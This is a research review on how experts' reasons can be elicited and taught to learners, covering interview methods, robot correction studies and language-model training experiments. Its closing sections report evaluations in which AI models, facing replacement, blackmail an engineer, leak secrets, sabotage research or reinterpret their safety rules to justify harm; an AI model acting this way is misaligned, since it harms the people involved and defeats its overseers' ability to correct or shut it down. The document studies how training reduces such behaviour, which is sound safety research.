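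In the critical decision method, the interviewer asks about one difficult case the expert remembers instead of asking general questions. They go through the case several times, first for the outline, then for the timing, then for what the expert noticed at each point and what she would have done if some detail had been different. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method with nurses who cared for premature babies. These nurses could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before laboratory tests confirmed it, and at first they attributed this largely to intuition or experience. When they went through real cases, they described specific signs, many of which were missing from the medical literature of the time.

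The method relies on memories that may be months old, which Ericsson and Simon warned against. But other people can check the signs against babies' medical records, whether or not the nurse responded to those signs. The "what if" questions also present changed cases, but the cases are imaginary, so her answers show what she thinks she would do.

In a 1987 review of elicitation methods, the psychologist Robert Hoffman recommended using tough cases because experts handle routine ones too smoothly to reveal much. *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, a later paper by Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, brought together methods from research on judgment, human factors, cognitive science and expert systems.

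D'Agapeyeff thought researchers exaggerated the difficulty. He reports that 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four conditions and agreed on draft rules, though these were far from complete. In his experience, experts talk freely as long as someone prompts them in the context of a real problem. He gives the example of a financial institution that handled estates. The law reduces the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000, but an expert would treat an estate of £5,200 in the same way. If asked for the rule, she would probably say "£5,000", and only a case just above the limit would show that she allows some leeway.

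| Method | What it captures best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | General rules and concepts, at little cost | Habitual steps, and any difference between real and plausible reasons |
| Thinking aloud | What the expert attends to during a case, and in what order | Automatic steps |
| Card sort | Distinctions between similar things | The order of decisions |
| Laddering | How concepts relate to one another | The order of decisions |
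| Critical decision method | Signs that matter in difficult cases | Routine work, and details that memory has lost |
| Watching without questions | What the expert does, and how often | The reasons, and cases that don't come up |

### Inferring tutors' reasoning from their corrections

A language model can also try to work out an expert's reasoning from her behaviour. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a model 700 exchanges in which primary-school pupils make a mistake in mathematics. Each exchange has two endings, the reply a novice tutor gave at the time and the reply an expert teacher would have given. The expert's reply corrects the novice's by replacing it, without a stated reason. In one exchange, a pupil thinks that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, has 10 left. The novice praises the attempt and awards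 a point. The expert also praises it, but suggests drawing 4 cookies and erasing the ones Mike ate.

The researchers gave 320 of these exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and told it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. It produced eight:

1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the pupil's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Provide a corrective example.
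6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check that the pupil has understood.
8. End with positive reinforcement.

The competing guide was based on interviews with four expert tutors about how they respond to mistakes. The team that had collected the exchanges conducted the interviews and condensed them into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Each step has a menu of options. Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write two more guides for comparison, one without access to the exchanges and one with access but limited to three steps.

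In the first of two studies testing the guides, GPT-4o followed each guide in replying to 122 mistakes it had not seen. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each read one guide or none, then wrote replies to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful and how caring they were, and in the first study also on how human they sounded. The second study resembles the test with strangers' sorting because it measures whether an explanation lets a newcomer act like an expert.

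| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guide | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, without exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Interviews with four experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, with exchanges, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, with exchanges, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Scores were 0.246 points higher with the eight steps than with the interviews in the first study and 0.517 points higher in the second, where novices using the steps scored about as well as the experts. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model made explicit what the experts knew but struggled to put into words.

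The breakdown of the scores supports a narrower conclusion, since the gains were mainly in caring rather than usefulness. In the first study, the eight steps raised the score for caring by 0.448 points, about 60% of the total gain over the interviews. Usefulness rose by 0.170, which could be chance. Among the novices, the advantage in caring was 0.818 points, and the difference in usefulness was again not statistically significant. Many novices seem to have taken the second step literally, since about 60% of the replies in that group began with something like "Great job" or "Good try".

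The experts did mention encouragement. The guide from the interviews includes "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student", each as one option in a long menu. But the interviews didn't convey that good tutors do this almost as a matter of course. Watching has a real advantage over asking here, because a collection of replies shows how often experts do something, which a list of things they might do does not. That doesn't show that the experts lacked access to their reasons, since an interviewer could have asked how often they praised a pupil who had got something wrong.

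The format of the guides may also have made a difference. When GPT-4o had to fit what it learned from the exchanges into three steps, its guide was no longer significantly better than the interviews in either study. An instruction like "Begin by acknowledging the effort" is easier to follow than a list of ten strategies to choose from. The cleanest comparison is therefore between GPT-4o's two unrestricted guides, where the instructions were much the same and the main difference was whether the model had seen the exchanges. Seeing them added 0.284 points in the first study and closed the gap by a further 0.571 in the second, so the corrections did contain information that the model lacked.

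Before GPT-4o had seen any exchanges, the guide it wrote from general knowledge of teaching led to about the same scores as the researchers' interviews with four experts. Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict this result, but a poor summary of good interviews would also produce it.

Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o two sets of general tips on responding to wrong answers, taken from university teaching centres' pages and not tied to any subject. Its replies scored about as well overall with these tips as with the eight steps. The eight steps did better on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, while the tips did as well or better on caring. GPT-4o therefore seems to have learned something specific to mathematics from the exchanges, although reaching a similar overall score didn't require watching an expert.

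The researchers offer a learning curve as evidence that the model was learning decision patterns and not just imitating a style. With one to three exchanges, the model's replies were unstable and scored near or below the experts' own. With many more, they were consistently better, and after a certain point further exchanges stopped helping. The curve isn't conclusive, because a model that was only picking up a tone of voice might improve in the same way.

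#### The AI judge

GPT-4o wrote the guides, wrote the replies in the first study and then scored them, so it may have favoured its own way of writing. To check this, Cho and colleagues had Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, rescore the replies, and the results were similar. They also repeated the whole first study with two newer Claude models from Anthropic, and the main findings held. GPT-4o can't have memorised the exchanges, because its training data ends shortly before they became public. The Claude models might have, since their data ends in 2025. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the interviews did better instead, so the method needs a capable model.

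Eight experienced tutors also scored 40 of the replies without knowing where each had come from. Their rankings matched GPT-4o's well for caring, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect agreement), but less well for usefulness, at 0.54. GPT-4o was therefore less reliable at judging usefulness, the quality that matters most for learning, and could easily have missed small differences in either direction.

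The judge also scored the expert teachers' replies no more than 0.05 points higher than those of GPT-4o with no guide. GPT-4o may already have been as good as these teachers at answering a single mistake, or the judge may have undervalued something the teachers do, such as keeping a reply short enough for a seven-year-old. Only pupils could settle that, and none read the replies. The judge's instructions define a useful reply partly as one that helps the pupil get similar questions right later, but the judge could only guess whether a reply would do so.

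The study is good evidence that a model can turn a few hundred unexplained corrections into advice that changes what novices write, but much weaker evidence that the advice contains the experts' reasons. GPT-4o gave a reason for the second step, that acknowledging effort helps to maintain "a positive learning environment", but nobody compared this with what the teachers had been thinking. The new mistakes also came from the same collection as the old ones. A changed-case test might include a pupil who is guessing to get through the lesson quickly, for whom "Great try!" could be the wrong thing to say.

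### Dialogue compared with writing alone

Other researchers have gone back to interviews to produce training material for language models. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, argue that an expert who writes down her reasoning on her own skips steps that seem obvious to her and delivers polished conclusions. They pair the expert with an intelligent questioner from outside the field, who keeps asking about whatever doesn't follow. Each hour of their spoken conversation yields 10 to 20 written examples of step-by-step reasoning.

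Their experiment on fiction writing compared 20 examples from dialogues with 20 that the same expert had written alone. Three AI models scored every example on five qualities without being told which method had produced it. The dialogues scored much higher on how natural the reasoning process seemed, averaging 4.80 against 1.30. They also scored somewhat higher on completeness and on how often the expert considered alternatives, but with so few examples these differences were not statistically significant. The examples the expert wrote alone contained more information for their length.

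Zou and Xu were themselves the questioner and the expert, so the person who wrote the solo examples had a stake in the dialogues doing better. Results from one pair also can't show whether the method works for others, especially since Zou and Xu attribute much of its success to choosing the right people. A transcript of two people reasoning is likely to sound more natural than an essay, but the reasoning in it may still be a plausible reconstruction. The experiment didn't test whether a model trained on the dialogues would make better judgments about new stories.

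The idea behind the method is still reasonable. An outsider's question can reveal a missing step that the expert would not have noticed, as happened with MYCIN's expert on spinal fluid. Dialogue can therefore help experts put what they know into words, even where it doesn't improve their access to their own reasoning.

### How AI developers collect expert work

Developers of language models pay specialists to supply examples, explanations and scores, but the forms they use limit what the specialists can express. Zou and Xu draw on accounts from people who annotate fiction. Some must describe every character with one of 20 to 30 fixed labels, such as "scheming" or "doormat". Others must summarise a chapter within a length limit so tight that they leave out the causes of events. An annotator may know exactly why a character lies but have no way to record the reason, a problem Gruber's physicians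 also had with ASK.

Rubrics convey more than a preference between two answers because they identify what was wrong or missing. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, that a specialist writes for judging answers to a particular task. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and an AI model uses them to score the answers. A criterion need not include the reason behind it, however, and its points can mix probability with harm, as the strengths in MYCIN's rules did.

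Recordings and interviews can preserve more of the expert's thinking. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a system for energy companies whose senior engineers are about to retire. It would collect the engineers' reports and emails, record interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, and record the engineers thinking aloud about real or simulated problems. A language model would extract facts, rules of thumb, warning signs and lessons, and a chatbot would use them to answer colleagues' questions. Cervera has no results yet. In the planned evaluation, the retiring engineer would be the main judge of the chatbot's accuracy. That would catch misquotations, but an engineer who is mistaken about her own reasons would approve an answer that repeats the mistake. Comparing the chatbot's advice with what she did in the recorded sessions would catch some of those errors.

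## Studies of people correcting robots

Interviews and rubrics collect words, but when someone pushes a robot's arm onto another path, the robot can learn only from the new motion and the moment of contact. Robot studies do have an advantage over studies of experts, because the researchers decide beforehand what the person is supposed to want and can measure how close the robot comes to it.

### Pushing an arm onto a better path

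In 2017, Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people with technical backgrounds test their learning robot, which changes the weights in its reward function after each push. The robot carried a cup and made one mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or passed over a laptop. Participants watched the wrong path and the right one, then tried to make the robot follow the right one with as little pushing as possible. They attempted each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a conventional one that returned to its old path after every push.

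People used less force and pushed for less time with the learning robot than with the conventional robot, and the resulting path was closer to the intended one. These differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. Participants rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the conventional robot, and one said it "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about". However, they found the learning robot's reactions no easier to predict.

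The robot in Bajcsy and colleagues' study had very little to figure out, because in each task it could learn about only two features, its speed and the one the experimenters had deliberately set wrong. The experimenters tested it only on the task that the person was correcting, and they leave open how it should apply what it learned to new tasks. The study is good evidence that a robot saves people work by treating a push as information, but it includes no changed cases.

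### What the moment of a push adds

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a much larger collection of corrections. At a university, 120 people each spent an hour supervising a robot arm whose task was to put shaped blocks into holes of the matching colour. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact it followed fixed plans, some aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour, and everyone received the full bonus. The 7,435 recorded episodes include 3,585 corrections.

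Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections that began in the first 90% of the robot's movement to study when people intervene separately from how they correct. One model learned only from the robot's movement before the person stepped in, on the assumption that this movement had looked worse and worse to the person. Another compared the person's new movement, point by point, with the robot's planned path. Using corrections held out from training, they tested how well both models could locate the right hole and predict how soon someone would step in.

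The new movement was the better guide to the hole, with an error of 0.07 against 0.16 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The movement before the intervention better predicted when people would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds against 1.2. Combining the two worked about as well on each task as the better one alone. The results were similar for people whose corrections the models had not trained on.

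Timing helps most while a correction is still under way. Wang and colleagues found that it improved guesses about where someone was taking the arm when those guesses were based on where the person had gripped it and which way they first moved. Timing stopped helping when the analysis included corrections near the end of the movement. It added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually let go very close to the hole.

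The same participants also tended to step in earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to take over when it stalled, which could have many causes. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, judged against a reference for each task. A clumsy action can still be part of a good correction, but a robot that treats every action as a sign of what the person wants will learn from a lot of noise.

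Neither study of the blocks tested the models under changed conditions, apart from using new participants. People corrected the robot because a red block belongs in a red hole, but the models learned to find a place on the board. Testing whether the models had learned the role of colour would require rearranging the holes. Both analyses used recordings, so no robot acted on what the models had learned.

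### Teaching a robot a missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have a robot ask to be taught a missing feature when none of its existing features explains a person's push. For example, someone might push the robot's arm away from a laptop when the robot has no feature for laptops.

1. The robot calculates that its existing features explain the push badly, and it asks the person for "feature traces".
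2. She places the arm where the problem is worst, directly above the laptop, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She does this about ten times, in different directions and from different heights.
3. The robot assumes that the problem shrank with every step of a trace. A trace of 39 positions, the average length, therefore yields 741 comparisons between pairs of positions. The robot trains a small neural network on these comparisons, which can then score any position.
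4. The robot goes back to the original push and uses it to estimate how much the new feature matters.

The person teaches one consideration separately from the rest, without using words. If she demonstrated the whole task, the robot would have to separate her concern for the laptop from her other concerns. A longer paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), applies the same idea to learning from demonstrations. The person first teaches each feature separately, then shows the robot how to combine them.

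The researchers first tested the method with traces from someone who knew how it worked. They checked the learned features at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace, and with the laptop in new places. They also had the robot plan routes between 100 new pairs of start and end points. On the whole, it did better than a robot that had learned from full demonstrations. These tests changed the situation only modestly, though a robot that had merely memorised a corrected path would have failed them. None of them removed the reason for avoiding the laptop, for example by emptying the cup, and the robot would presumably have made the same detour if they had.

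The researchers also helped the robot by choosing which inputs it learned from. When the network received both the positions and the orientations of the arm, it picked up coincidental links between them and learned poorly, so the researchers trained it on one or the other. Making that choice required someone who already knew what the lesson was about.

Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out using the real arm. Their features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the expert's. But the experimenters had described each feature to the participants beforehand. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as someone who has just pushed a robot might. They add that a person may know what is missing, such as comfort, but find it too abstract to teach.

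### Asking before the next demonstration

A robot that has all the right features may still not know which of them a person had in mind. Merker and colleagues tested their remedy, a robot that names the feature it is unsure about, with 12 people and a real arm carrying a mug. They told everyone the four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, keep away from electronics and keep away from people. The robot's earlier demonstrations had neglected one of these. Each participant gave new demonstrations in three conditions:

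- The robot asked for a demonstration and gave no guidance.
- The robot first showed how it would carry the mug.
- The robot named the feature it was uncertain about, in words that an experimenter read out.

Showing the robot's own attempt comes closest to ordinary correction, because the person sees a mistake and has to work out its cause. People often got the cause wrong and emphasised an objective that the robot had already learned, even though they had only four to choose from and had just heard the list again.

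When the robot named the feature, its learned reward function improved by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available movements. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its own attempt. The improvement was small but statistically significant.

Most of the benefit came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After asking about the laptop, the robot could assume that the person was attending to the laptop, so it learned mainly about that feature and relied on the earlier demonstrations for the rest. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations made the reward function worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. People who heard the question kept the mug hardly any further from the laptop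 on average, though they became less consistent about the other objectives.

People also interpreted the wording of the question differently. When the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than in the other conditions. Others moved the mug as far away as they could. Five participants preferred the question, five preferred to see the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

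The experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature. In simulations, the robot had to identify the feature itself, and its questions still generally led to better results than questions about random features. The tests scored movements that the learned reward function selected, but the four objectives stayed the same and no test removed the reason for any of them.

### Corrections in words

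A person can name the feature a robot is missing in a sentence. FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University, learns from short typed corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" According to *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the system gives each correction to GPT-4o, which can add, broaden or remove a feature. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each feature matters.

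The main test is a sequence of five scenes in which the objects on the table change. In the version with a full cup of coffee, the user wants to protect all electronic devices.

1. The table holds only a bowl. The user wrongly thinks it matters and writes "Go near the bowl."
2. A laptop appears, and the user asks the robot not to spill on it.
3. The bowl is now next to the laptop, so the robot is drawn towards one and away from the other. The user says to ignore the bowl.
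4. A phone lies beside the laptop. A robot that has learned only about the laptop steers clear of both, and the user approves.
5. The laptop is gone. That same robot now carries the coffee over the phone.

In the fourth scene, the robot can behave correctly even if it has learned the wrong lesson, and the fifth scene changes the situation so that the mistake shows. At every stage, the researchers scored what the robot had learned on all five scenes, including those it had not yet reached. FLEX typically learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and continued to do well as corrections accumulated. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as they picked up irrelevant features.

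In a simpler grid world, the user says "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the robot should also avoid a hot kettle but ignore the fridge. In scenarios that only required broadening a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 out of 1, while a system that could only add features scored 0.59. GPT-4o scored 0.72 when it rewrote the whole list of features in one step, though a newer model might need less structure.

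Twelve people also watched the robot's current movement and the intended one in a simulator, then wrote their own corrections. They rated FLEX above both competitors for understanding what they wanted. The researchers later combined these written corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preference by the end of the sequence.

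The user's sentence about the laptop gives part of a reason, since it mentions spilling, but it doesn't mention phones. FLEX extends the correction to phones by prompting GPT-4o for the purpose behind it, then broadening the feature to a property that the designers have listed for the objects. The laptop and phone are both listed as "metal" and "electronic", and nothing in the user's sentence rules out metal. GPT-4o selects "electronic" based on prior knowledge of how coffee damages electronics.

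The robot learns a category, which covers more cases than the original correction but can still differ from the reason behind it. A robot that avoids electronics would carry coffee over a handwritten notebook, which a spill would also ruin. It might also take a detour around a phone when the cup is empty. The five scenes vary the objects on the table but not what the robot carries, so they can't show whether FLEX would handle an empty cup correctly.

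All the preferences in the study were also common sense: keep coffee away from electronics, candles away from paper, and bowling balls away from wineglasses. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. For example, a user might want the robot to avoid a particular phone because its alarm goes off when anything moves nearby. If the user said "stay away from my phone," GPT-4o would probably infer the wrong reason.

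### Motion, words and questions compared

No experiment here compared pushing and typing as ways to correct the same mistake, so any comparison between them is indirect. Motion shows amounts better than words do. Someone who moves the arm away from a laptop shows what distance is enough, whereas FLEX ignores the "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop". It is easier to identify what matters with words, and a language model can extend them to objects that nobody mentioned. A robot can also ask a question to establish what a wordless demonstration is about, which gives the demonstration some of the same advantage.

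| Study | Form of correction | What was new in the test | A case that would test the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajcsy and colleagues | Push | Nothing | A cup that can't break |
| Wang and Fitzgerald | Guiding the arm to a hole | People | The same board with the colours swapped |
| Bobu and colleagues | Traces, at the robot's request | Arm positions, routes and the laptop's place | An empty cup near the laptop |
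| Merker and colleagues | Demonstration after a question | Movements | An empty mug near the laptop |
| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | Typed sentence | Objects | A notebook in the path of the coffee |

FLEX has the most demanding test of the five and the most background knowledge, but it doesn't separate the two. It could have tested how much the words contributed by giving GPT-4o a description of a wordless push away from the laptop and asking for the likely purpose. GPT-4o might well have answered that coffee damages electronics.

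### Reasons that came from the experimenters

In all these studies except the one behind *Q-OIL*, the experimenters set the goal by showing people the right path, describing the feature, listing the objectives or giving them a colour to match. Participants in the *Q-OIL* study used their own judgment about when to step in. Setting the goal makes exact scoring possible. It also means that these experiments test expression and uptake but hardly test access, the step at which Clancey's physicians failed.

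Even small studies are useful for those two steps. Ten people were enough to show a large saving in effort. Some participants misjudged what Merker's robot lacked, even though they had a short list of objectives and no other work to do. An expert with dozens of considerations and a job to finish will probably find it harder to work out what an agent has misunderstood. The successes are harder to extend to experts. FLEX works when a consideration has a common name and most people share it, but much of what a specialist knows has no common name and is valuable because most people don't know it.

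The nurses who recognised infections in premature babies, from signs they could not list at first, are a better model of expert judgment than a student steering a mug around a laptop. A robot could not have asked about such a sign unless somebody had already put it on the robot's list of features. Feature traces don't require a name for the sign, but they do require a person to move deliberately from more of it to less, and a nurse can't do that with a baby's colour.

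Researchers studying expert judgment would have to let specialists object for their own reasons, and later ask them to judge new cases where the likely reasons lead to different answers. The researchers would no longer have an exact score, because nobody would know the right answer in advance.

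## Training experiments that add reasons to examples

Experimenters can get around that problem by supplying the reason themselves, so they know which answers follow from it. They train two copies of a learner on the same behaviour, give one copy the reason as well, and compare the two on new cases to test uptake of the reason.

### Correcting the explanation as well as the answer

A learning program that gets the right answer for a bad reason usually goes uncorrected. To fix this, Teso and Kersting (2019) proposed in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* that the program show its reasons along with its answer.

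1. The program picks a case, predicts its label and highlights the features that most influenced the prediction, such as certain words in a document.
2. The user corrects the label if it is wrong.
3. If the label is right but some of the highlighted features are irrelevant, the user marks those features.
4. The program makes copies of the case with the marked features changed at random and the label kept the same, and it trains on the copies.

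The last step automatically produces altered copies of the cases. Each copy looks different but has the same right answer, so the marked features no longer help predict it.

Teso and Kersting tested corrections on 70,000 small pictures of clothing, each with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch matched the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network that received no corrections got 98% of the training pictures right but only 48% of the test pictures. Corrections in the form of one altered copy of each training picture raised the test score to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%.

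They also used an existing set of tiny images in which two rules always gave the same label, so the labels could not show which rule was right. When the simulated user corrected the learner's explanations by marking features according to one of the rules, the learner moved towards that rule, but only if it was designed to rely on few features. A learner that could spread its weight across both rules hardly changed, so the same correction may succeed or fail depending on the learner.

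The users in these tests were programs that always marked the right features. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) worked with a plant biologist instead. Their team infected sugar beet with a fungus that causes leaf spot, placed discs cut from the leaves on agar (a nutrient jelly), and photographed them at many wavelengths. A network told healthy leaves from infected ones with 99% accuracy, which seemed too good for a hard problem. Maps of the image regions it relied on showed that it identified infected leaves largely by the agar, which reflected light differently under them.

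The biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The team then retrained the network to minimise a total with an extra term:

total = errors in the answers + λ × sensitivity to the background + size of the weights

Sensitivity here means how much a change in the background would change the prediction, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. After retraining, the network relied on the leaf itself, and often on the visible spots it had not used before.

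Its accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 95%. To test it without the misleading clue, the team replaced the background of every test image with an average colour. With one choice of colour, the original network scored 50%, the same as chance, and the corrected one scored 82%. With another, the original scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. The correction therefore passed a real changed-case test.

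The correction was easy, though, because anybody can see that jelly isn't a leaf. The biologist didn't have to explain how she recognises the disease. She ruled out one bad reason and left the network to find a better one. With ordinary colour photographs, which lack the most informative wavelengths, the team never completely stopped the network from using the background. Schramowski and colleagues also concede that scientific experts don't always know the reasons for a prediction.

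### One set of examples, two sets of values

With a language model, the teacher can write the reason down. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of doing this on a large scale. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, and later fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour. Some also write a model spec, a document that describes how the model should behave. Li and colleagues add a stage between the initial training and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on AI-written documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

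In their simplest experiment, they wanted to teach a model to prefer affordable things, using only conversations in which an assistant prefers, say, cream cheese to Brie. Those choices are consistent with a preference for affordable things, but also with a preference for American things, or with no wider value at all. This is a testable version of the underdetermination problem from the theory of corrections.

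Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by loyalty to America. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, each on documents about one spec. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations. When asked about art, transport and fashion, the copy trained on the affordability spec consistently preferred the more affordable items. The copy trained on the loyalty spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

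Reading a lot of text about affordability or America explains only part of the result. Copies of the models that read the documents but skipped the cheese conversations showed the value less strongly in new areas, so the examples contributed as well as the reason.

The same method worked on a more serious problem. In a test called agentic misalignment, a model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. For this test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec that draws partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to explain how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no tools or emails.

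| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: harmful actions | Qwen3-32B: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the middle row, the model also gets reasons, written into each example, so the table mostly compares two ways of giving it reasons.

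The advantage of the documents narrowed as Li and colleagues increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With few examples the documents helped a great deal, and with them Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many reasoned examples to reach the same result. At the top of the range, fine-tuning with reasoning caught up, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. The test was then too easy to distinguish the methods, and each point on the curve comes from one training run, so nobody knows which would do better on a harder test.

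### Reasons compared with more rules

Li and colleagues tested whether the documents helped because they covered more material, in which case a longer list of rules would have done as well. XCON's maintainers kept adding rules for years. The study compared three specs built around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

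Both longer specs reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. The two specs differed most clearly on what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets one of its own safety rules to justify doing harm.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

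This is some of the best evidence that reasons have an effect that extra text alone doesn't. It is also plausible, because a model that has learned why a rule exists should be less likely to interpret it as permitting what it was meant to prevent. But policy misuse is only one way a model's reasoning can go wrong, and the subrules worked too. For a supervisor who can't explain her reasons, writing more rules is a reasonable second choice.

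### Teaching Claude why

Three days after the cheese experiment appeared, Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which applies similar ideas to its own models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers had reported that models from several companies, including Anthropic, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The new paper describes attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. It averages misconduct over three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

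They first tried generating scenarios much like the test, keeping about 10,000 responses in which the assistant didn't misbehave, and training the model on those. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

In the next attempt, the researchers generated the responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training, so the model saw only the responses. The assistant in these responses behaved well too, but it usually discussed the ethics of its choice. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and the results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 responses.

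The most efficient dataset contained no scenarios like those in the test. Instead, its examples show an assistant advising a user who faces a difficult decision. In one printed example, a security architect at a power grid faces fast automated attacks and wants to relax a rule that requires a person to approve any defence that might affect more than 10% of the network. The rule was introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to suggest a new limit and says it would first want to know why that response went wrong, because raising the limit is dangerous if the causes are still there. Claude is judging the rule by the reason for it, as Clancey's doctor did with the advice on tetracycline.

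| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that data | about 1% |
| Advice to users, with one twenty-eighth as much text as the row above | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

The last row is the most puzzling. To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted each response with instructions to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. A fresh copy of Claude then read the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. The dataset barely worked without this rewriting step.

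Kutasov and colleagues think the advice data works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. The rewrite may well have added reasons, but it may also have made the advice more careful, more honest or better written, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. It shows for certain only that the quality of the responses mattered a great deal.

The comparison between 15% and 3% has a similar weakness. In a printed example from the first dataset, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats could sabotage a rival system. It declines, saying that sabotage would compromise its integrity. This is a brief reason, so the label "behaviour alone" does not quite fit the first dataset. In the example from the other dataset, the assistant lists its obligations at length and plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The responses therefore differ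 in how much reasoning they contain and also somewhat in what the assistant does.

Performance in unfamiliar situations is a better sign that a model learned something general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios like the test. Training on one kind of temptation seems to have taught Sonnet 4.5 mainly about that kind. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice also did best in a broader automated assessment.

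### When an irrelevant sentence helps too

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) aimed to reproduce the effect in an experiment small enough to analyse in detail. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 150 maths problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box. Then they asked it for things like gift ideas and technical help and counted how often it boxed the answer. In other versions of the training data, they put the same sentence at the start of every solution.

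| Sentence at the start of each training solution | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The second row, which De la Fuente and Conmy call a reason, states a policy without explaining why anyone should box an answer. In the terms used for corrections, it supplies the scope, because the word "always" extends the habit beyond maths. The examples alone leave open whether the habit extends that far. A supervisor who can't explain a correction can often still say how widely she means it to apply, and this experiment suggests that it's worth asking her.

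The policy seems to work partly because the model writes the sentence itself before answering and then follows it, but this doesn't fully explain the effect. A version that varied the sentence's position, tested on a slightly newer model, reached 95.6%. When the researchers did not train the model to reproduce the boxed answers, it still boxed 97.4% of answers outside maths.

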